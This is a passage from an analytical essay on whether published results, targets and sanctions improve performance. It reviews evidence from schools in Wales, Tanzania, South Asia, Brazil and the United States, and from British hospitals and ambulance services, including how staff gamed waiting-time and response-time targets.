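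The gap in GCSE results may also overstate the difference in learning. England's tables ranked schools on these results, so English schools had a reason to raise them by any means available, including coaching for the exam and steering pupils towards easier subjects. If they did more of this after 2001 than Welsh schools did, some of the gap reflects gaming in England rather than lost learning in Wales. Burgess responds by citing PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds that he argues schools cannot cram for. Wales scored below England on PISA and fell further behind between the 2006 round and the next. But both rounds took place after Wales had stopped publishing tables, so we cannot tell from them whether the gap opened when publication stopped. Burgess himself says many factors affect the PISA results.

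The Welsh study is still among the better evidence that publicity matters without formal penalties, because the government stopped publishing the tables while schools kept the same exams. It is weaker evidence about who applied the pressure. Parents in England could use the tables to avoid a weak school, and falling applications might force that school to improve. Burgess thinks publicly identifying low scorers was perhaps as important, but Wales lost both pressures at the same time, so the study can't separate their effects. The Welsh education minister called the PISA results alarming, and in February 2011 he announced a national system for grading schools.

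### Rankings in Tanzania that few parents saw

In Tanzania, one of these channels could hardly work from the start. Only 31% of candidates passed the exam at the end of primary school in 2012. In 2013 the government launched a reform called Big Results Now in Education, which set a target of 80% by 2015. Schools had previously received only a list of the pupils who passed. Under the reform, the government published every school's average score and its national and district rank.

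Cilliers, Mbiti and Zeitlin (2020), in *Can Public Rankings Improve School Performance?*, used exam data for all primary schools from 2011 to 2016. The ranking covered every school at once, so there were no unranked schools for comparison. They assumed that it would put most pressure on schools at the bottom of a district, and compared these with the middle 60%, before and after the reform. Districts differ so much that in 2011 a school with the national average score could be in the bottom 5% of one district or the top 5% of another. This let them compare schools of equal quality but different rank, and so separate the effect of the ranking from the recovery that usually follows a bad year. In the one pre-reform year they could test, a low rank had no detectable effect on the following year's scores.

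After the reform, schools in the bottom tenth of their district gained a little over four points the next year on an exam marked out of 250, relative to schools in the middle. The study reports this as about 0.20 standard deviations of school averages in its introduction and just over 0.25 in its results. The pass rate in these schools rose by 5.8 percentage points, from a base of 15%, and about 1.8 more pupils passed per school. Schools in the second-lowest tenth gained less.

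The same schools also entered about two fewer pupils for the exam, out of roughly 48. Tanzania ranked schools on their average score, so a school that lost a weak candidate moved up. Suppose 48 pupils would have averaged 80, and the two weakest would have scored 30. Without those two the average is 82.2, so their absence alone would supply about half of a four-point gain. Cilliers and colleagues made a similar correction with their own data and found that the improvement remains statistically significant unless the missing pupils would have averaged below 27, about the level of the worst school in the country. The number of pupils who passed also rose, which excluding pupils can't directly cause, so some of the gain was real.

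The missing pupils do not seem to have repeated Grade 6, since enrolment in that grade did not rise, and neighbouring schools did not take them in. Cilliers and colleagues conclude that the pressure led some children to leave school before their final year. Researchers usually associate such exclusion with high-stakes systems, but here it followed from a ranking with no money attached. The government had promised grants to thousands of the most improved schools but had paid them to 120 by October 2016.

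It is unclear how the schools improved. Low-ranked schools received no more teachers, textbooks, grants or inspections than others, and their teachers were no more often in class. Tests of fourth-graders showed no change, so the gains were probably confined to the exam year. Schools may have put on extra revision lessons, which the surveys did not record. The improvement is the most encouraging result in the school evidence for standards without support, because the schools got more pupils through the exam with the resources they already had. But it was measured against middle-ranked schools, so it overstates the ranking's national effect if those schools relaxed once they knew they were safe, and understates it if they worked harder too.

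### Reports for parents, and reports for teachers

Two experiments in South Asia gave similar information to different groups of people. In Pakistan, Andrabi, Das and Khwaja chose villages at random in rural Punjab and gave parents report cards with their child's test scores and those of the local schools. Many of these villages had several private schools competing with the government ones. Average scores rose by 0.11 standard deviations, private schools cut their fees by 17%, and more children enrolled. A study of test scores alone would have missed the benefit of lower fees. Cilliers and colleagues describe their effect as similar in size, but they measure it in standard deviations of school averages, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

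Muralidharan and Sundararaman tested a feedback programme for teachers in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Teachers received the results of diagnostic tests, with an analysis of their pupils' strengths and weaknesses, and observers visited their classrooms. The feedback carried no rewards or penalties, and it stayed within the school, so parents did not see it. Teachers worked harder while an observer was in the room, but their pupils did no better on independent tests than pupils in schools outside the programme.

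The Indian and Pakistani experiments differ in more than whether parents or only teachers received the information, so that difference may not explain their results. The Indian schools were government schools, while the gains in Pakistan were much larger in private schools than in public ones, according to Camargo, Camelo and colleagues (2014), whose *Information, Market Incentives, and Student Performance* describes an early version of the Pakistani study. Perhaps informing Pakistani parents mattered because they were paying customers, and the same cards would have done little in a village with only a government school.

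Camargo and colleagues make a cleaner comparison, using schools in São Paulo. In 2006 Brazil's education ministry began to publish school averages on the ENEM, an exam for pupils finishing secondary school, but only for schools where at least ten pupils had sat it in 2005. Two years later, private schools just above this cutoff outscored those just below it by 0.2 to 0.7 standard deviations. Public schools showed no average gain. The exam and the publication rule were the same for both kinds of school, but private schools' revenue depends on their reputation, whereas public school teachers had secure jobs and pay that did not vary with results.

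The estimate for private schools is imprecise and comes from schools with very few candidates, so it may not hold for large ones. The study found no change in the kinds of pupils who attended or in the resources it could observe, which suggests that teachers, managers or pupils changed what they did. The gains were in private schools that had scored below the private-school median. Public schools that had scored above the public-school median did worse after publication. Good results may have led them to ease off, although the study does not establish this.

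### Who reads the results, and what they can do

Tanzania shows that publishing results can have an effect without a market for schools, although the São Paulo evidence alone might suggest otherwise. Tanzanian parents had little choice of school, and hardly any of them knew the rankings. Even among chairs of school committees, who are probably the best-informed parents, only 22% could estimate their school's rank in the district, and 2% its rank in the country. Head teachers and the district officers above them did know the rankings. Nearly three-quarters of heads could estimate their school's district rank, but fewer than a fifth could estimate its national rank.

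Schools responded to their rank within the district, which was the ranking these officers used. Schools at the bottom of a strong district improved even though they might stand near the middle of the country and so had little to fear from the national list. In districts where the rankings had arrived, more than nine in ten officers called head teachers together to discuss them, and some berated the lowest-ranked schools in front of the others. Some officers joked that the reform's initials, BRN, stood for "Better Resign Now". They were under pressure themselves because they had signed performance contracts.

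A head teacher in that room faced no formal penalty, but the person with authority over her district's staff and money had read her school's result and said so publicly, which is much more than posting the result on a website. This practice also cost little, which may be why it survived when most of the reform's other parts ran short of funds.

For published results to change a school's behaviour, the people who read them must have power over the school and also want the result that the standard measures. Brazilian voters can remove a mayor, while Tanzanian parents cannot remove a head teacher. But many Brazilian voters care more about clinics or jobs than schools, and some seem to treat a good school score as a sign that the mayor is neglecting other services. Publishing the Ideb therefore gives mayors mixed signals. In contrast, Pakistani parents who compared fees and scores wanted much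 the same thing as the researchers who printed the report cards.

This makes it hard to predict a standard's effect from its text. Two governments could publish identical targets and results, and schools would respond in one country and ignore them in the other, depending on whether a superior or a paying customer was reading them.

There is little evidence on what happens when nobody outside a school sees its results. The Andhra Pradesh trial comes closest to testing this, and it found no gain in learning. But it gave teachers a diagnosis without a target to reach, so it did not test whether a private target might have helped.

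## What sanctions add in schools

American states began to hold schools accountable for test results at different times and in different ways, so researchers can compare publicity alone with publicity plus penalties. Only 12 states had an accountability system that covered individual schools in 1996, but 39 had one by 2000. Some just published a report card on each school, while others also attached consequences to a school's results.

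### Report cards and consequences in the 1990s

Hanushek and Raymond (2004), in *Does School Accountability Lead to Improved Student Performance?*, compared these states using the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to a sample of pupils in each participating state. Schools face no penalty for a poor NAEP result, so they have little reason to coach pupils for it. They compared the average score of a state's fourth-graders with that of its eighth-graders four years later, who were the same cohort but not the same individual pupils.

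Hanushek and Raymond had two cohorts in maths and two in reading, so they could allow each state its own rate of progress and test whether pupils progressed faster in the years when an accountability system was in force. They adjusted for parents' education, school spending and changes in the share of pupils that states excluded from the test. They entered results for white, black and Hispanic pupils separately, which gave 348 observations from 42 states.

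The table gives their basic estimates for a system in force throughout the four years, compared with no system. Their test statistics imply the ranges in the last column.

| System | Extra gain, in NAEP points | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Report card only | 0.7 | −2.5 to 4.0 |
| Consequences | 3.3 | 0.9 to 5.8 |

Hanushek and Raymond conclude that reporting results has minimal impact by itself and that accountability works through consequences. The table supports the claim about consequences better than the claim about reporting. States with consequences did better than states with no system. The estimated effect of report cards is near zero, but it is so imprecise that the true effect could be as large as the estimated effect of consequences. The study therefore doesn't show that report cards have no effect.

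Whether consequences add anything to report cards depends on how pupils' scores are averaged. Using separate averages for each racial group, Hanushek and Raymond can reject the hypothesis that report cards and consequences work equally well, but only at the 10% level, which is looser than the usual 5%. Their earlier estimates, which used one average for all pupils in a state, showed no statistically significant difference between the two. Those estimates therefore support the claim that accountability raises scores, but not the claim that consequences are the reason. Splitting the averages by race adds observations but no new states or policy changes, so the stronger result rests on far fewer than 348 independent observations.

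The effect of consequences is also smaller than it may look. Hanushek and Raymond put it at 0.22 standard deviations for white pupils, but they divide by the spread of state averages, 16.2 points, which is much narrower than the spread of individual pupils' scores. When they let the effect differ by group, consequences added about 6.5 points for Hispanic pupils, 3.4 for white pupils and 1.4 for black pupils. The gap between black and white pupils therefore widened, although the policy was meant to narrow it.

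Carnoy and Loeb (2002) reached a similar overall result with a different method. They scored each state on the strength of its accountability and found that eighth-graders' maths results improved more in states with higher scores. However, their index combined measures aimed at schools with measures aimed at pupils. Hanushek and Raymond point out that it also did not account for when each state introduced its system. The study is therefore better evidence of a correlation between strong accountability packages and faster gains than of a causal effect from penalties for schools.

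States that adopted consequences may also have done other things for weak schools. Florida, for instance, gave its low-rated schools priority for extra educational help while threatening them with vouchers. If a measure records only whether a state had consequences, the estimated effect of those consequences will include the effect of that help.

There is also evidence that information can change behaviour without a formal penalty if it reaches the right people. Lee (2019), in *Essays in the Economics of Education*, studied two North Carolina districts that began receiving value-added scores, which estimate how much each teacher contributes to pupils' progress. Guilford County shared the scores with every principal, while Winston-Salem/Forsyth County shared them only with the teacher's current school. Maths scores rose by about 0.1 standard deviations in Guilford, mainly because the less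 effective teachers improved. Average scores did not change in Winston-Salem, because small improvements among weaker teachers offset a decline among stronger ones. A Guilford teacher who hoped to move to another school had a reason to care about her score even though no rule penalised a low one. This fits the evidence from Tanzania, where schools responded to rankings that their superiors read.

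### No Child Left Behind

The No Child Left Behind Act, which President George W. Bush signed in January 2002, extended consequences for school performance to the whole country. It required every state to test pupils in reading and maths each year from grade 3 to grade 8, and at least once in high school. States set yearly goals for the share of pupils who should be proficient, and the goals had to reach 100% by the 2013–14 school year. A school that met its goals made "adequate yearly progress". A school could fail to do so because a single group of pupils, such as those with disabilities, fell short, although the law allowed some exemptions.

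The penalties applied to schools that received federal Title I money, which is meant for schools with many poor pupils. They grew each time a school missed its targets again. The first miss brought only a threat. After that, the school had to let pupils transfer to better schools in the district, then pay for tutoring, then take "corrective action", and finally plan and carry out a restructuring, which could mean new managers. Tutoring is a form of support, so the sequence combined sanctions with support.

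No Child Left Behind took effect in every state at once, so no state could show what would have happened without it. Dee and Jacob (2009), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, therefore compared states that had already attached consequences to school results with states that had not. The law changed relatively little in the first group, so scores there indicate how scores elsewhere might have moved without it. Dee and Jacob extended each group's earlier trend beyond 2002 and measured how far actual scores departed from it. They estimated the law's effect by subtracting the departure in the first group from the departure in the states where consequences were new.

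Dee and Jacob estimate that by 2007 the law had raised fourth-graders' maths scores by 0.22 standard deviations. Eighth-graders also improved in maths, but the evidence is weaker and the gains came mostly from low-achieving pupils. Reading scores did not improve in either grade. In a companion study, *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools* (2010), Dee and Jacob report the same contrast between subjects and find that disadvantaged pupils gained most in maths. Their effect is considerably larger than Hanushek and Raymond's, although both figures are 0.22, because Dee and Jacob divide by the spread of individual pupils' scores.

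A nationwide gain of 0.22 is large for a school reform. But penalties may explain only part of it, because the law introduced published results and targets along with the penalties in states that had no earlier accountability system.

The estimate also depends on how well the comparison states stand in for the others. If the law also raised scores in states that already had consequences, for example by making their penalties harsher, the estimate is too low. If the states without consequences happened to adopt a better maths curriculum after 2002, it is too high. Wong, Cook and Steiner evaluated the law with two separate comparisons in *No Child Left Behind* and described both comparison series as "non-equivalent" in the subtitle, but no better comparison was available for a national law.

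The difference between maths and reading recurs in the studies below. One plausible reason is that children learn most of their maths in school but pick up much of their vocabulary and general knowledge elsewhere. If so, penalties for low reading scores press schools to improve a result they only partly control.

### What each penalty added in North Carolina

The law's fixed cut-offs let researchers study each penalty separately. A regression discontinuity analysis of North Carolina schools from 2002–03 to 2008–09 compared pupils' progress over the following year in schools that had narrowly missed their targets and schools that had narrowly met them. Each comparison included only schools that had missed the target equally often before.

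A school that missed a target faced a new penalty and the threat of the next one at the same time. Researchers can partly separate the two effects in North Carolina, where seven districts had permission from 2006–07 to reverse the first two penalties, so that tutoring came before transfers. The rest of the state followed in 2008–09. The table gives effects in standard deviations.

| Position after a narrow miss | Maths | Reading |
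|---|---|---|
| First miss, with transfers threatened | +0.047 | No clear effect |
| First miss, with tutoring threatened | +0.028 | No clear effect |
| Transfers or tutoring in force | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Fourth miss: corrective action | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Fifth miss: restructuring plan | No clear effect | −0.06, borderline |
| Sixth miss: restructuring carried out | +0.055 | +0.026, borderline |

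These effects are small, and some are not robust. The 0.047 effect of the threat of transfers disappears when the analysis uses only schools very close to the cut-off, though the result for restructuring in maths is much more robust. Corrective action seems to have helped schools that went through the penalties in the usual order, by 0.07 to 0.08, but not schools that began with tutoring. With this many estimates, one or two would probably look significant by chance.

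The early threat had some effect, the middle penalties had little, and restructuring had an effect again. If harsher penalties simply motivated schools more, the effects should grow from the top of the table to the bottom, so restructuring probably worked through something other than fear. About 20% of teachers normally left these schools each year, and restructuring raised that by three to five percentage points. It also seems to have increased principal turnover, although that estimate is imprecise. The new staff may have run the schools better. In the cost-benefit model, replacing staff changes the unit itself rather than increasing the expected penalty p·f.

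The early threat looks more like an incentive. In schools that had just missed their target for the first time, scores rose mainly among pupils in the lower half of the range, those most likely to bring the school back up to its target. The analysis found no matching loss among stronger pupils.

The law as a whole raised fourth-grade maths by 0.22, while none of its penalties added more than about 0.05 in maths, because the two designs measure different things. Suppose the target is 60% and one school reaches 61% while another reaches 59%. Only the second has missed, but both know that the target will rise, and the first could easily miss next time, so both have a reason to work harder. The comparison at the cut-off measures only the effect of the extra pressure on the school that missed, so its estimate can be near zero even if the system as a whole has a large effect.

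Sanctions may also have less effect on schools that are already under pressure to meet other targets than on schools that are not. North Carolina already had its own accountability system, with bonuses for schools whose pupils made good progress, so the federal penalties added to existing incentives. In Florida, West and Peterson found that the federal threat of transfers made no difference, and they attributed this to the state's own voucher threat. One study found that the same federal threat raised scores in Wisconsin, while another found that it lowered them in Maryland.

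### Two readings of Michigan's school labels

In 2011 the federal government began offering states waivers from the main requirements of No Child Left Behind if they identified their worst schools and intervened in them. Michigan received its waiver in July 2012 and published two lists of schools the next month. "Priority" schools were the bottom 5% on a ranking that combined pupils' scores, their progress and the gap between strong and weak pupils. "Focus" schools had the widest gaps, though some had good average results.

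Priority schools had to choose one of four plans, which ranged from replacing the principal to closing the school, and by 2015, 60% had chosen the mildest plan. Focus schools had to discuss their data with their district and decide on changes. Many schools on both lists also received outside advisers, so Michigan combined sanctions with support.

Hemelt and Jacob (2017), in *Differentiated Accountability and Education Production*, compared schools on either side of each cut-off and found that neither label had an appreciable effect on staffing, the mix of pupils or achievement. They found some evidence that Focus schools briefly narrowed the maths gap, but only because stronger pupils' scores fell while weaker pupils' scores stayed the same.

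Lee used the same cut-offs and agrees about Priority schools, but he finds that the Focus label raised average maths scores by 0.052 standard deviations. Low-achieving pupils made the gains without a loss to the others, and reading scores did not change. The maths gains came entirely from schools that received Title I money. Only these schools would have to reserve 10% of that money for improvement work if they were still on the Focus list a year later. Lee concludes that the label's stigma did not lead schools to improve unless money was at stake.

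The two studies reach different results for Focus schools largely because they use different tests. Michigan published the lists in August 2012 and tested pupils that October. Lee uses the October 2012 test because it would help decide whether a school stayed on the list. Hemelt and Jacob use the October 2013 test, when schools had had a year to plan and begin reforms. The results are compatible, since schools with money at stake may have made a quick push before the 2012 test and then achieved little with the reforms that followed.

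If so, Lee's finding is about a short burst of effort. Two months is very little time to improve teaching, but long enough to revise the topics likely to come up. Lee acknowledges that the threat may have increased teaching to the test.

The role of money is also uncertain. The effect in Title I schools differs significantly from the effect in other schools only for pupils at the 25th percentile. Title I Focus schools started with lower scores, so they may have had easier improvements to make. According to Hemelt and Jacob, these schools, unlike other Focus schools, also had to offer their pupils transfers in 2012–13 and had an adviser in their district office. Any of these differences might explain part of the result, though an adviser could hardly have achieved much by October.

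The penalty was mild. A Title I school that stayed on the list would have kept its money but had less freedom in spending it. If Lee is right about the cause, school managers will make an effort to avoid even a modest restriction on their budget. That would be useful to know, because such a restriction is much easier to impose than closure. But the evidence is weak, because it covers only one set of schools in one state over two months.

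### When the penalties eased

The federal waivers also offer a rough test of what happens when sanctions weaken. By 2011 the deadline for 100% proficiency was close, and the goal was plainly out of reach. Many schools were moving towards the harsher penalties, and Congress had not changed the law. Turner reports in *Kids' test scores began declining way before COVID* that 38 states had relief from the law in the 2012–13 school year. By the autumn of 2015, 43 states had waivers.

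Congress replaced the law in December 2015 with the Every Student Succeeds Act, which took full effect in 2017–18. States must still identify their lowest-performing 5% of schools and intervene in them, but they have more freedom in how they intervene. Schwartz (2026), in *The U.S. Is in a 'Learning Recession.' Is NCLB's End to Blame?*, reports that districts must write improvement plans for these schools and that the state steps in if the plans fail. She also cites recent analyses showing that the schools often had no clear strategy and no money to carry one out.

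The waivers and the new law kept penalties, but a school could avoid intervention by staying out of a small group at the bottom. Under the old law, nearly every Title I school could expect to miss its target eventually, because the target was rising to 100%. The change moved the average school closer to having a standard alone, with its results still published.

Scores began to fall at about this time. The current dispute over the reason follows *From Learning Recession to Learning Recovery* (Center for Education Policy Research at Harvard University, May 2026), the report of the Education Scorecard, a joint project of researchers at Harvard, Stanford and Dartmouth. It covers about 35 million pupils in grades 3 to 8. Maths scores rose so much from 1990 to 2013 that the average fourth-grader in 2013 could do what the average sixth-grader could do in 1990. After 2013 maths scores fell, while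 reading scores stalled and then fell too. *Anatomy of a 'Learning Recession'* (2026) reports that reading scores fell about as much before the pandemic as at its height.

The Scorecard proposes two main causes for the 2013 downturn in scores: the retreat from test-based accountability and the spread of social media among children. On accountability, it cites earlier studies that suggest consequences helped to raise scores. It adds that scores turned down at about the same time as the waivers sharply reduced the number of schools that states singled out for improvement. Thomas Kane, one of the authors, says districts learned that "nobody was looking over their shoulders", and compares the change to turning off a smoke alarm.

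*Anatomy of a 'Learning Recession'* reports that the authors acknowledge they lack firm evidence of cause. Kane told Schwartz that accountability played a role while scores were rising, but that its role in the decline is harder to determine. He is less guarded in a statement published by the Harvard Graduate School of Education, where he says the decline began after policymakers "switched off the early warning system" and social media took over children's lives. The statement gives only the order of events, but many readers will take it as a causal explanation.

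The alarm metaphor is also a little misleading, because states kept testing pupils and rating schools. The waivers required them to measure pupils' progress and hold schools accountable for it. Most schools no longer faced the prospect of a penalty, and some probably also lost the attention that came with it. If the policy change caused the decline, that would be evidence that published ratings cannot replace sanctions, as Hanushek and Raymond argued from the 1990s data.

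To get a waiver, a state also had to adopt new academic standards, align its tests with them and set up systems to evaluate teachers and principals. If any of this disrupted teaching, scores could have fallen for reasons unrelated to weaker penalties. Comparing states with and without waivers would not separate the two effects, because the new standards and the weaker penalties arrived together. There would also be few states left for comparison, since 38 were excused in the same school year.

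Social media fits the dates about as well. Turner cites survey data from 2014–15 in which roughly a quarter of American teenagers said they were online "almost constantly", and by 2022 nearly half did. In international data the heaviest users tend to be lower-achieving pupils, and the gap between the highest and lowest performers widened before the pandemic in many other countries. Those countries never had No Child Left Behind, so its end cannot have widened their gaps. But the survey figures are for teenagers, and the Scorecard's pupils start at about age eight, so the social media argument needs evidence that much younger children were also online a great deal by 2013.

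Accountability explains some parts of the record better than others. Maths scores were already rising in 1990, when few states held schools accountable, so accountability can explain only part of the long improvement. The differences between subjects are even harder to explain this way. Dee and Jacob found that No Child Left Behind raised maths scores but not reading scores, so relaxing it should have hurt maths more. Yet The New York Times' *Why U.S. Test Scores Are in a ‘Generation-Long Decline’* (2026) reports that reading scores in 2025 were below those of a decade earlier in 83% of districts, compared with 70% for maths. The pandemic and the recovery affect both figures, but Sean Reardon, another Scorecard author, says the decline before the pandemic was also particularly visible in reading.

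The end of broad sanctions remains a plausible cause of part of the decline in maths, but a much less convincing one of the decline in reading. It could still have contributed to the reading decline if state systems of the 1990s had helped reading before the federal law arrived. Hanushek and Raymond's estimates, which pool the two subjects, are consistent with that. Schools may also have cut back on reading once the pressure eased, even if the pressure had never raised scores. The Scorecard does not provide the evidence needed to support either possibility.

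Even in maths, sanctions may have worked partly through the help they prompted. Schwartz interviewed Anjanette McNeely, a Utah teacher who returned in 2009 to a school that was close to missing its targets. McNeely found that the district, under pressure to meet them, had hired tutors, brought in consultants and appointed stronger administrators. She said the work taught her how to collect data and adjust her teaching. If many districts responded like this, a study that compares states with and without sanctions will include the effect of such help in its estimate of the effect of sanctions.

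## Hospital targets with and without sanctions, and the gaming of measures

British hospitals allow a closer comparison than American schools between targets that managers could lose their jobs for missing and targets they could safely miss. Until 1999 one government set health policy for England, Scotland and Wales. Hospitals in all three belonged to the National Health Service (NHS), which is free to patients, but many people waited more than a year for a planned operation. Devolution then gave Scotland and Wales control of their own health services. Over the following years health spending per person rose at a similar rate in England and Wales, but the two governments treated hospitals that missed their targets very differently.

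### Star ratings in England, extra money in Wales

In 2000 the English government announced that it would cut the maximum wait for planned admission in steps, from 18 months to six by the end of 2005. From 2001 to 2005 it also published a *star rating*, from zero to three, for every hospital trust (an NHS body that runs one or more hospitals). Six of the nine key targets used in the ratings concerned waiting times. Twelve trusts received no stars in 2001, and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. Trusts with three stars won public praise and more freedom from central control.

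Wales at first dropped its waiting-time targets, then brought them back in 2001, mostly as an aspiration, according to *Naming and shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009). The Welsh government did not rank hospitals, and it allowed some trusts a number of breaches without telling the public. By 2003–04 Welsh trusts had 104 targets of all kinds and were unsure which took priority. Managers also believed that failure would bring extra money. From April 2004 the government paid other hospitals to treat patients who had waited more than 18 months, at no charge to the hospital that had kept them waiting.

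The Welsh government assumed that hospitals were already doing their best, so one that missed a target must need more resources. Bevan (2010), in *Performance measurement of "knights" and "knaves"*, calls this treating managers as "knights". Wales therefore had a standard with some support and no sanction, rather than a standard alone, and hospitals received the support because they had missed the target.

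### What happened to waiting times

Besley and colleagues counted the patients on the waiting lists of 159 English and 12 Welsh trusts at the end of each quarter from June 1999 to March 2006. They used a difference-in-differences design to estimate how each new English target changed the number of patients who had waited longer than the target allowed.

| English target | Patients counted | Estimated effect per trust | Average English trust, June 1999 | Average Welsh trust, June 1999 |
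|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | Over 18 months | −192 | 0 | 221 |
| 15 months | 15 to 18 months | −191 | 73 | 171 |
| 12 months | 12 to 15 months | −194 | 227 | 228 |
| 9 months | 9 to 12 months | −273 | 510 | 509 |

Besley and colleagues conclude that the first three targets eliminated the waits they covered in a typical English trust, and that the nine-month target cut the number of patients waiting nine to twelve months by 67%. The last two rows give the most persuasive evidence, because English and Welsh trusts started from almost the same position.

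English trusts had nobody waiting over 18 months in June 1999, so the first row's estimate of 192 fewer such patients per trust can only come from what happened in Wales. Much of the second row's estimate must come from Wales too. If Welsh lists grew partly because missing targets brought in money, the estimates overstate how much better a target with sanctions works than one with neither penalty nor reward.

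Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, compared England with Scotland instead. Scotland kept an older guarantee of 12 months and in 2000 added an "expectation" of nine months by the end of 2003. It did not publish each hospital's waiting times and monitored them only weakly. Relative to Scotland, the English policy shortened the average wait by 13 days and the 90th-percentile wait, which only one patient in ten exceeds, by 55 days. In an earlier analysis, *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2007), the same team estimated that the number of patients waiting over six months fell by about 20% and the number waiting over twelve months by about 60%.

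English hospitals achieved this partly by treating more people. Planned admissions rose by 11% relative to Scotland, and emergency admissions did not suffer. Because the study compares only two countries, any other English reform of the same years could have produced the difference. The study therefore also compared English hospitals by the share of patients on their waiting lists who would breach the target within the quarter unless treated. When that share was one percentage point higher, the hospital admitted almost 1% more patients. This makes it more likely that the targets were responsible.

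### What the comparisons cannot separate

Neither comparison includes hospitals without a target. Propper and her colleagues acknowledge that they compared a strictly monitored target backed by sanctions with an aspirational one, and did not test targets as such. We therefore cannot tell from the results whether the Welsh and Scottish targets had any effect.

England also introduced publicity and dismissals at the same time. Bevan argues that performance measurement works only if it can damage reputations, which requires figures that are reliable, widely publicised and broadly understood by the public. Bevan and Wilson (2013), in *The success of 'naming and shaming'*, combine the hospital results with the evidence from the Welsh school tables and call reputation the key driver of improvement. That may be right for schools, where Wales changed only the publicity. But half the English chief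 executives whose trusts got no stars in 2001 lost their jobs, and nobody can tell from the waiting lists whether the others feared bad publicity or dismissal. Bevan also had a stake in the question, having worked on the ratings as a director of the health regulator, according to LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*. He has since documented much of the gaming the ratings caused.

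Another problem with the Welsh comparison is that hospitals in Wales received money for failing. In the cost-benefit model used earlier, a unit that meets the standard gives up any payment for missing it, which adds to the cost of compliance. With private results and v = 3, 15% of units act. If failure brings a payment worth 2, only 5% act, the same share as with no standard. So a gap between England and Wales could come from English sanctions, Welsh payments or both. Scotland is the better comparison because Bevan says its government failed to hold hospitals to account but does not say it gave them money for failing. Besley and colleagues, however, think perverse incentives persisted in both Scotland and Wales.

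The targets also differed. By 2005 the target maximum wait for planned admission was 26 weeks in England and 78 weeks in Wales, so a Welsh hospital could meet its target with waits three times as long as the English maximum.

Ambulance services avoid this last problem. All the UK countries aimed to reach 75% of calls about possibly life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, report that only England included this target in its star ratings and only England met it, while the others missed it by large margins. In England, the target dated from 1996, yet in 1999–2000 some services reached only 40% of these calls in time. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, show that after the target entered the ratings in 2002–03, even the worst service reported nearly 70%.

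This is the strongest British evidence that services can stay far below a standard for years when there are no sanctions for missing it. Even so, some services might have been slower before 2002 without the target. In a similar case later, according to LSE, Scotland's health service caught up with England's after the Scottish government held it more strictly to account for meeting targets. But the English ambulance services recorded their own response times, and some of the improvement they reported was false.

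### Two tasks and one target

A target can do harm even when everybody reports honestly. Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom explained why in a 1991 model of workers with several tasks. If an employer can measure only some of the tasks, strongly rewarding those tasks draws effort away from the rest.

Suppose an eye clinic has 100 staff hours a week. It spends x hours on new patients, whose waiting times count towards a target, and y hours on follow-up appointments, which no target covers. The benefit to patients is 10√x from the first task and 10√y from the second, so each extra hour on either task does less good than the one before. Staff who care equally about both groups divide their time evenly.

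Now the government attaches a penalty to the target, and staff start to give double weight to the benefit to new patients. They maximise 20√x + 10√y, so they choose x = 4y.

| Situation | Hours on new patients | Hours on follow-ups | Benefit to new patients | Benefit to follow-up patients | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 50 | 50 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 141.4 |
| Penalty, same hours | 80 | 20 | 89.4 | 44.7 | 134.2 |
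| Penalty, 120 hours | 96 | 24 | 98.0 | 49.0 | 147.0 |

In the second row, the benefit to new patients rises by 26%, so the published figures look excellent, but patients as a whole are 5% worse off. The third row shows that a penalty can still do good overall if it makes people work longer or better. In this example, total hours must rise by at least 11% for patients as a whole to be better off. Even then, follow-up patients are worse off, and the published figures don't show it.

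The effect of a penalty also depends on how staff divided their time before it. If they had given new patients half the weight of follow-ups, the clinic would have begun with 20 hours on new patients and 80 on follow-ups. The same penalty would then produce the even split and raise the total from 134.2 to 141.4 without any extra work. A penalty on one task does the most good when that task has had too little attention. When an important task cannot be measured and already gets about the right amount of effort, Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument supports weak incentives on the other tasks.

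Reducing waiting times seems to have been a neglected task in English hospitals. Propper and her colleagues found no harm to other hospital work in their main measures. The death rate within 30 days of an emergency admission for a heart attack fell by 2.1 percentage points relative to Scotland, from an average of about 16%. Propper's team suggests that staff shared the goal, because nearly everyone saw long waits as a problem, and that generous funding made reorganisation easier. Besley and colleagues add that the star ratings also covered deaths, readmissions and inspection results, which limited how far a hospital could neglect other work.

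Death rates would miss many kinds of harm. One major English hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments. Bevan and Hood cite a parliamentary report that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, a figure that is probably an underestimate.

### How hospitals and ambulance services gamed their targets

Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it becomes, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. Hospital staff can respond to that pressure by changing which patients they count, when they start timing a wait, or what they write in the record.

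Ambulance records contain some of the plainest evidence of gaming. If a service reports honestly, the number of calls at each response time should decline fairly smoothly past the eight-minute limit. Some services instead had a spike at eight minutes and very few calls just after it. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under the limit. Services also decided which calls counted as life-threatening, and the share they classified this way ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Even accurate times would have measured little of the services' work, because the limit was designed around cardiac arrest, which makes up less than 5% of ambulance work, according to *Prioritizing novel and existing ambulance performance measures through expert and lay consensus*.

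Emergency departments had to treat and discharge or admit patients within four hours. Bevan and Hood describe several ways in which hospitals met this target without lasting improvement:

- They drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period when the government measured performance.
- They left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which kept those ambulances from other emergencies.
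- To meet a separate limit on waits for a bed, they put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

A version of the problem persists. Edwards and Black (2023) describe emergency departments moving patients to potentially unsuitable accommodation just before the four-hour limit.

Patients' reports suggest that some of the improvement was real. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said the same. Either hospitals overstated their performance or patients misremembered. The survey figure had still risen from 69% two years earlier. Since a hospital gained nothing when a patient misremembered in its favour, this eight-point rise is better evidence of improvement than the official figure.

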